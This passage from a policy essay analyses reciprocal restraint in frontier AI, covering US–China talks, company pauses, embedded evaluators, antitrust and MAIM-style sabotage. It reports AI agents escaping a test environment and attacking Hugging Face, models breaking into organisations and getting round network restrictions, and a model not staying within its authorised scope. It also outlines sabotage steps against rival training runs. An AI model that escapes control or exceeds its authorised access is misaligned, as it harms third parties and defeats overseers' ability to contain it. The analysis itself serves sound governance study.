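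Simplicity is probably not the only reason those bans did better. The same review finds that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable, and submarines and bombers were very valuable. Morrow's data gave only thin support to the idea that legal clarity changes how warring states behave. CNAS also attributes the success of the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently partly to how little armies gave up, since they could still use lasers that dazzle temporarily.

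Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge a major exception to the case for bright lines. The American–Soviet nuclear arms treaties had complicated rules about which weapons each side could build, yet several lasted for years. Lamberth and Scharre explain that these treaties needed only two parties and limited development and production in peacetime, rather than use in war. An agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI would share both features. Soldiers need simple rules because they must recognise a forbidden act at once, but treaty officials can spend a month checking conduct against detailed definitions. The wartime evidence for bright lines is therefore less relevant to AI than it first appears, provided that a response to the other side's conduct can wait that long.

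In September 2026, Liu Chong argued that AI develops too fast for anyone to fix a boundary between safe and unsafe. He proposed that China and the United States track how risks change and match each level of risk with a level of response. Liu directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese news report, dates his article to 28 September, shortly after the American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks on AI.

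The two sides would begin by agreeing on shared terms: what degree of autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop a training run. Liu did not ask them to adopt the same industrial policy or exchange model parameters. 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report on the same article, adds that Liu put mutual understanding ahead of writing comprehensive rules all at once. He hoped for minimal cooperation that would survive even if the technological rivalry worsened.

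Graded responses have an advantage in the repeated game. In the table of false accusations, one mistake ends the bargain. If a doubtful test result led only to questions, and a worse one to a slower training run, a mistake would do much less damage and the two sides could tolerate a higher f. The soldiers' custom of sending back two or three grenades and then stopping had much the same effect.

But Liu's scheme still has a red line, at the boundary where a developer must stop training. Each of the four boundaries between its five levels would need a measurement, and GPT-5.6 Sol could have landed on several levels at once. The proposal, as reported, also sets no penalty for a government that interprets the scale in its own favour. It is a plan for managing shared risks, such as a model that escapes control, where both sides want the warnings to work, whereas under a mutual limit one side may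 want them to fail.

An American negotiator might add that the scheme would suit China. Liu also complained that most leading American models are closed to outside scrutiny and called on American companies to disclose more about their risks. A system of shared definitions and disclosure, without a binding limit, would give China information and require little of it in return. Liu's point about the speed of change could still be right.

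Other Chinese scholars want firm lines. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Tsinghua University, proposes starting with a hierarchy of risks but also wants the two countries to define and recognise each other's red lines on national security. Zeng, Guan and colleagues in Beijing argue that clear red lines are crucial to preventing AI from threatening human existence. The disagreement does not follow national borders, and American and Chinese advocates of red lines face the same problem of measurement. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* attributes this problem to the technology itself. The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly straightforward, and inspectors have long experience of policing it, whereas the same AI model can speed up research and help to kill people.

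### Would revision or a joint panel help?

Governments could adjust a compute limit that drifts. To keep it at the same level of ability, they would have to halve it every nine months at the ImageNet rate. With yearly reviews, the limit would be about two and a half times too high just before each review. That error is tolerable beside the other uncertainties, but if every adjustment needs both governments' consent, whichever side benefits from the old figure can block the change. The negotiators would do better to write a schedule into the original agreement, so that the limit falls automatically unless both sides agree to stop it.

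Even if the limit falls on an automatic schedule, violations would become harder to detect. After 30 months, a limit that began at 10^26 would stand at 10^25, and a site too small for satellites to pick out could exceed that within a year. Governments would then depend on chip inventories, reporting devices and informers to verify a rule they had chosen because it was easy to check.

A joint technical panel could handle questions that numerical thresholds can't settle, such as how to score a model that cheats. China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations, carries a proposal for a committee of officials and outside experts that would keep updating shared guidelines for testing AI systems for dangerous autonomy and power-seeking. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other of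 AI accidents and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

The formula suggests that such a panel would help most by reducing false accusations. Suppose that, with T = 5, engineers who met regularly could clear up enough misunderstandings to cut the chance of a false accusation from 30 to 10 per cent a round. For the bargain to hold, the victim would then need to recognise only 31 per cent of real breaches, instead of 71 per cent. The panel would therefore be worth having even if it never caught a cheat. It could best prevent misunderstandings by fixing the scoring rules before anyone had run the test, when neither government yet knew which rule would favour it.

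A panel is much weaker against a government that intends to cheat. The 1972 treaty on missile defences between the United States and the Soviet Union set up such a panel, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed compliance in private. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far inland in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989.

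The rule about location was as clear as any compute limit, but the exemption for purpose made it ineffective for six years. The United States could wait because a half-built radar gave no decisive advantage. With a response window of several months, as in Gan's example, requiring a panel to agree before either side could act would reduce c almost to zero in the only cases where c mattered. An AI agreement could use a panel to define terms and examine doubtful results, but each government would have to remain free to resume its own training before the panel reached a decision.

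## Restraint among AI companies in 2026

No two governments had agreed to any limit on frontier AI by the end of 2026, but several companies showed restraint during the year, most of them publicly. Their conduct is the closest thing yet to a test of whether AI rivals reciprocate restraint.

A company that stops training because its own model has escaped control might have stopped even without competitors, so its pause is weak evidence of reciprocity. An offer to hold back if rivals did the same, followed by their acceptance, would be better evidence, but that happened much less often.

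### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing if it could not meet those safeguards. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

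Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It also blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The argument fits the model of a repeated game. A company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do gives them no reason to stop, because they can continue without fear of retaliation. Earlier versions of the policy had already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, so the change was less abrupt than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

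But a promise that depends on a comfortable lead will seldom apply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the leading American companies only a few months apart. One careless rival close behind would release Anthropic from its promise, much as one non-signatory's entry into a war voided the Hague declaration on gas.

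### Pauses after accidents

In July, leading AI laboratories admitted in a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that they faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Their account closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The letter did not stop any training runs, though accidents soon stopped some.

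That same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 95 per cent of them ran a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Four pauses or delays followed within three months.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What had gone wrong |
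|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber-security tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusted new safeguards, with no date given | An agent in training had got round network restrictions |
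| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The first three rows are based on the companies' own announcements, and the last on a Wall Street Journal report. Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face attack, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that the training had stopped. To confirm it, a rival would have needed the power meters and chip records that verification researchers are still developing.

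OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August and Anthropic announced its own on 31 August, but these dates do not establish that the companies were responding to each other. Anthropic had disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, so it had its own reasons to stop. Morrow warned against the same inference about armies that begin to mistreat prisoners in the same week. Neither company presented its pause as an offer that a rival could accept.

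Gelman's account of the trenches fits these pauses better than Axelrod's, because a company whose agents attack third parties has immediate reasons of its own to stop. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A company with such reasons can pause without reciprocity from its rivals, and it will resume once its own problem seems solved, whatever they are doing.

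Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks such self-interest is enough. In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. He compared this to a carmaker that keeps designing faster cars but does not sell them until they are safe.

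If Zuckerberg is right, the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that cheated on safety would lose its customers. But customers can punish a company only for what it sells them, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model that was not for sale. Elon Musk made a similar distinction when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Rivals can easily see that a company has withheld a release, but not whether it is using the model in its own research.

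### A pledge that a rival matched

The closest thing to an exchange began on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, as some banks do for their supervisors. Amodei called this the key step to making any commitment on pace verifiable.

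Anthropic immediately and unconditionally committed to embedded evaluators, and tit-for-tat also opens with unconditional cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would do so too. Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

Altman may have been acting more from the same alarm as Amodei than in response to his move. He said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also already discussing a joint body to test advanced models, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July. Still, one company named a concession and its main rival promised the same one within hours, which did not happen with any of the pauses.

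OpenAI then took 65 days to sign agreements with four outside organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

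Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

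OpenAI's reply points to a weakness in the original pledge, since nobody had agreed what "employee-like" access meant. More than 100 researchers and others had tried to define it in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four partners, seems to be doing contract work, and if so it would probably fail that test.

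On 29 September, between the pledge and the agreements, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a looser promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which limits how fast they train models. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it presented them as part of its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. The governments Morrow studied had also preferred whichever reading of their obligations suited them.

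Anthropic has not fully kept the pledge either. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving them full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect. So the conflict between access and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found between states has also appeared between companies in the same country, even though the evaluators were not working for a rival.

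Anthropic also has no sensible way to retaliate in kind. If it thought OpenAI had broken the pledge, it could send its own evaluators away, but that would not harm OpenAI and would mainly hurt the public. Reprisals against prisoners have the same problem. The pressure on OpenAI has come from researchers and journalists instead, which makes the pledge an example of what Peeler calls diffuse reciprocity.

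Amodei (2026) openly relies on this kind of pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice, though his evidence is his own hiring experience. The method seems better suited to practices that require little sacrifice than to a long delay, which a rival could praise while exploiting it.

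Even evaluators with generous access would not show a rival whether a company had slowed down unless they were asked to check that. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and they are also slow. If a team like Apollo's reported only at the end of its four months, a rival might not learn that a company had broken a six-week pause until nearly three months after the pause ended.

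### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of about that length. Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November until at least January. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

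This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company delaying its work without an accident prompting it, but Anthropic did not stop all development. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged in a note that it would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also said that the delay would grow if security was not good enough by January. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

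Rivals again had to rely on the company's word. They could see that no new model had appeared, but a model that began pre-training in November would not have been ready by December anyway.

OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal from Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also describes OpenAI as echoing the call for guardrails. A shared limit on future systems might matter more than a six-week delay if governments ever adopted one. But the proposal required no immediate sacrifice from OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had already given up training time.

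The length of the delay suggests how long a company can hold back alone. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay that nobody matched would use up about half the lead. The year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk is about nine to seventeen times as long as that delay. A company that wanted that much time would need its rivals to slow down too.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the six-week delay. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the rise is consistent with a delay too short to change anyone's view of who would win.

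Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Mowshowitz argues that he should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. His answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to pausing alone, an objection that reciprocity could in principle remove.

### What competition law allows

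Unlike battalions, American companies that want to slow down together have to contend with competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to develop models more slowly can look like such a restriction. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

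Within eight days, both remarks were evidence in a lawsuit. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, building their complaint from the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow for safety's sake, but they object to private coordination as a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility.

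Lawyers disagree about how strong such a claim is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose. He thinks the companies would have been on safer legal ground if they had talked about writing safety protocols together and treated slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. He thinks the law protects such agreements as ancillary restraints, which are limits that serve a larger lawful collaboration.

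If AI companies agree on a common safety standard, they could end up treating it as a maximum instead of a minimum. In a European case, carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Regulators therefore have a reason to watch safety agreements among AI companies, even when the companies mean well.

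Few officials favour an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares the problem to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but cautions that the policy does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Critics outside government are harsher. Hanley and Rao (2026), for example, call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

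Competition law therefore probably leaves room for shared safety tests and warnings, but a direct agreement on development speed would run a serious risk of breaking it. Companies have more room for restraint without an agreement, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not an illegal agreement. One company may slow down, and another may independently decide to do the same.

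Trench truces were also unspoken, so officers had no agreement to find, but soldiers could hear whether the other side was firing. Companies that cannot observe each other's training would need to exchange schedules and compute plans, and a court would probably treat that exchange as evidence of an agreement. Tacit restraint therefore carries the least legal risk but is the hardest for companies to check.

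Legislation would avoid this difficulty, because companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring. Unlike states at war, they also have a government above them that could punish a defector, so they would not have to rely on retaliation. Amodei now wants a federal law that requires embedded evaluators, restricts the use of AI to improve AI, and lets regulators block training or deployment that they judge too dangerous. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so such a law may not pass soon. It also would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei's plan depends on keeping them behind through tighter chip controls and protection against model theft. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club whose founders had written the membership rules before announcing the guest list.

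## The United States and China: talks, incident warnings and threats of sabotage

A binding limit on both American and Chinese developers would require an agreement between the two governments. Their leaders met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of accidents and, according to an American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has accepted a limit on what it may develop.

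### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no means of checking that either country does so.

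The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed course in spring 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals. Shortly after Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

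At the Washington summit of 24 September, the United States and China established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also uses the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but to describe relations in general, not a limit on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

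Paul Triolo told VOA he expects that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country would trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents to it.

Such a channel could let a government disown an attack it had not ordered, much as the Saxon soldier's apology did in the trenches. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network, Washington could quickly say that it had not ordered the attack, and Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. The comparison is an inference, and the apology worked partly because the British had other evidence of how the Saxons behaved. The channel would do little to reveal a secret training run, because it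 would rely on the government responsible to report it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider agenda in a speech on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared testing practices could eventually help to define a limit, but the speech did not commit either country to withhold a model that failed a test.

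Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The reported wording leaves each government a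 good deal of room to interpret it in its own interest, because a human is involved even if a commander approves whatever a machine recommends.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### What each government says about slowing down

Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. The day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" (Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026)). At the end of the September summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In Shenzhen, he said people had to be careful with the technology, but he opposed any attempt to "control or stifle" it.

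China's position is less clear. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to company heads who wanted to slow AI down. But Guo was answering a question about Amodei's essay, which also urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China. He could therefore have been criticising the slowdown, the chip controls or both. He did not offer a mutual slowdown or say whether China would accept one without the chip controls.

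Analysts also disagree about how much China would give up by slowing down. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that China sees several races in AI and concentrates on applying the technology across its economy. If so, it would lose little from a limit on frontier models and have little temptation to cheat. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the United States, doubts this. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, and he reports that some Chinese engineers were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A country in that position might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, then break it once it had. American officials cannot easily tell which account is right, because China would now be talking about applications in either case.

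### Sabotage in place of retaliation

A government that discovered a breach could resume its own training, but that would be too late if the response window had closed. It might instead try to stop the rival's project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, based a theory of deterrence on that possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to damage.

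Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation that begins with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that is not enough, a state can attack openly through computer networks, for example by disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply. The steps after that are missile strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. They want rivals to understand these steps in advance, and they recommend building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

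Unlike retaliation in kind, sabotage lowers q, the chance that the breach wins. The table shows how likely sabotage would have to be to succeed for restraint to remain the better choice. It uses the earlier payoffs and assumes that a breach is detected after one round and that a cheat whose project fails ends up in an ordinary race.

| Value of a decisive win, W | Undisturbed breakout wins 30% of the time | Wins 60% | Wins 90% |
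|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No sabotage needed | 26% | 51% |
| 10 | 34% | 67% | 78% |
| 20 | 69% | 84% | 90% |
| 100 | 94% | 97% | 98% |

To sabotage a project, a government has to find it in time and then do enough damage. If it had an 80 per cent chance of each, sabotage would work 64 per cent of the time. That is just short of the rate required when a decisive win is worth 10 and an undisturbed breakout would win 60 per cent of the time. For the most valuable wins, sabotage would have to work almost every time.

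Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to see how close a rival was to superintelligence and could not count on an attack to stop it. The evidence on hidden training runs partly supports him, since a rival could probably spot a large new site but not a company using a finished model to speed up its own research. An attack on a data centre also does not affect the researchers, their methods or any copy of the model stored elsewhere.

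It is also unclear what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems that improve their successors with little human help. David Abecassis of MIRI objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals would struggle to recognise when AI had reached that point and might do so too late, so they would need an earlier, more visible line. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not depend on perfect visibility or precise red lines. Nuclear deterrence did survive considerable vagueness, but an invasion of West Berlin would have been unmistakable. By contrast, companies already use AI in AI research and do so a little more each month.

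The upper steps are the most likely to lead to war. A missile strike on a data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Under MAIM, the side that wants to preserve the balance attacks first, whereas under mutual assured destruction each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. Opinions differ widely on how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a study by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect a state even from a rival with superintelligence, a nuclear power that fell behind would have little reason to risk such an attack.

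Sabotage also differs from a returned rifle grenade because it can benefit the saboteur even when nobody has broken a limit. A country that is behind gains whenever the leader's training run fails. If the leader expected sabotage whether or not it kept to an agreement, the threat would give it no reason to comply. Covert sabotage is also a weaker deterrent because a laboratory that blames a failed run on its own engineers does not learn that cheating is punished. These inferences from the repeated game suggest that MAIM would need some way for a state to show that it was complying, and for its rival to show that it would then leave the project alone.

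### Chips, minerals and trade

The United States and China can also punish each other without sabotaging each other's AI projects. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been using American AI chips in data centres abroad, and the new rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day.

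China can also apply pressure through export controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and that China could also reimpose controls on rare earths. The two countries had already imposed such restrictions on each other in the 2025 trade war before agreeing a truce, which runs until 10 January 2027 according to the same newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

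Reciprocity between these two governments therefore already works to some extent in trade. Each can see the other's measures as soon as they are published, respond within days, and withdraw its own when the dispute eases.

The formula for the detection lag can be used to estimate roughly what such sanctions could add to an AI agreement. Suppose that a discovered breach led to a race and to sanctions that cut the cheat's payoff by 2 a round, lowering P from 1 to −1. With T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, the longest lag at which keeping the limit is the better choice rises from six rounds to ten. If a breach might bring a permanent win, sanctions help less as the prize, W, grows. When W is 10 and detection takes one round, they raise the highest tolerable chance of a decisive win from 20 to 34 per cent. When W is 100, they raise it only from 1.8 to 3.7 per cent, because a cheat expecting so large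 a prize can accept the loss of trade. The calculation also leaves out the harm that sanctions do to the country imposing them, which makes sanctions less likely to last.

Chip exports are a special case because they affect how fast a country that breaks an agreement can keep training. But a sanction already in force cannot serve as a punishment. Washington restricts chips to stay ahead of China, whatever China does about frontier training, so Beijing would gain no chips by holding back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the problem from the Chinese side, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it while limiting access to frontier computing.

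Washington still has some leverage. It allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors under licence, and Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. Access to chips in foreign data centres would be better leverage, because a supplier can switch off a rented chip on the day it learns of a breach but cannot recall one it has sold. The November rule tries to block that access in advance. A reciprocal bargain would allow it as long as monitors found that China was complying, though this would also help Chinese developers in the meantime.

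### Can a leader promise not to use its lead?

Sabotage and sanctions both address a rival that might cheat. Patell and Guest, two AI policy researchers, consider a rival that might attack out of fear. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it to destroy the Chinese state, it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make such an attack less likely by promising never to threaten a rival's survival. They call this restraint, but the promise would limit only how the United States used its AI, not whether it kept developing it.

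The promise could prevent an attack even if it were only partly convincing. An adversary has reason to attack only if it thinks a decisive advantage is possible, the United States will get one, and the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. Suppose the adversary considers its own destruction three times as bad as the war it would start, and is certain its attack would work. It then gains by attacking only if it thinks its chance of being destroyed is above a third. If it thinks each of the three propositions is 70 per cent likely, given the ones before, that chance is 34 per cent and it attacks. If American assurances lowered the third to 50 per cent, the chance would fall to about 25 per cent and it would hold back. If it were 90 per cent sure of each of the first two, the assurances would have to lower the third to 41 per cent.

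Even this much reassurance is hard to provide. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that penalties that constrain the United States today may not constrain it once it has overwhelming power. Breaking a promise usually damages a president's reputation, but voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and other governments might no longer be able to. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has two years left in office.

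Spending money to prove good faith does not help either. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any American government, and crushing its rivals is worth another 50 to an aggressive one. A restrained government would spend up to 10 on a gesture to prevent the attack, but an aggressive one would spend up to 60, so it could copy any gesture a restrained one would make.

A penalty works better if it falls only on a government that breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest placing assets in escrow. The United States would lose them if it attacked a rival's sovereignty and otherwise get them back. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 50. The holder would also have to be able to keep it from a country with a decisive advantage, which by definition could take most things by force.

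The strongest assurance would be to make the act impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help destroy another state. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse. The system might also help design a successor without the restriction. A foreign government would have to confirm that the known models had the safeguard and that no secret models existed, which would require the same search for hidden data centres as verifying a limit on training.

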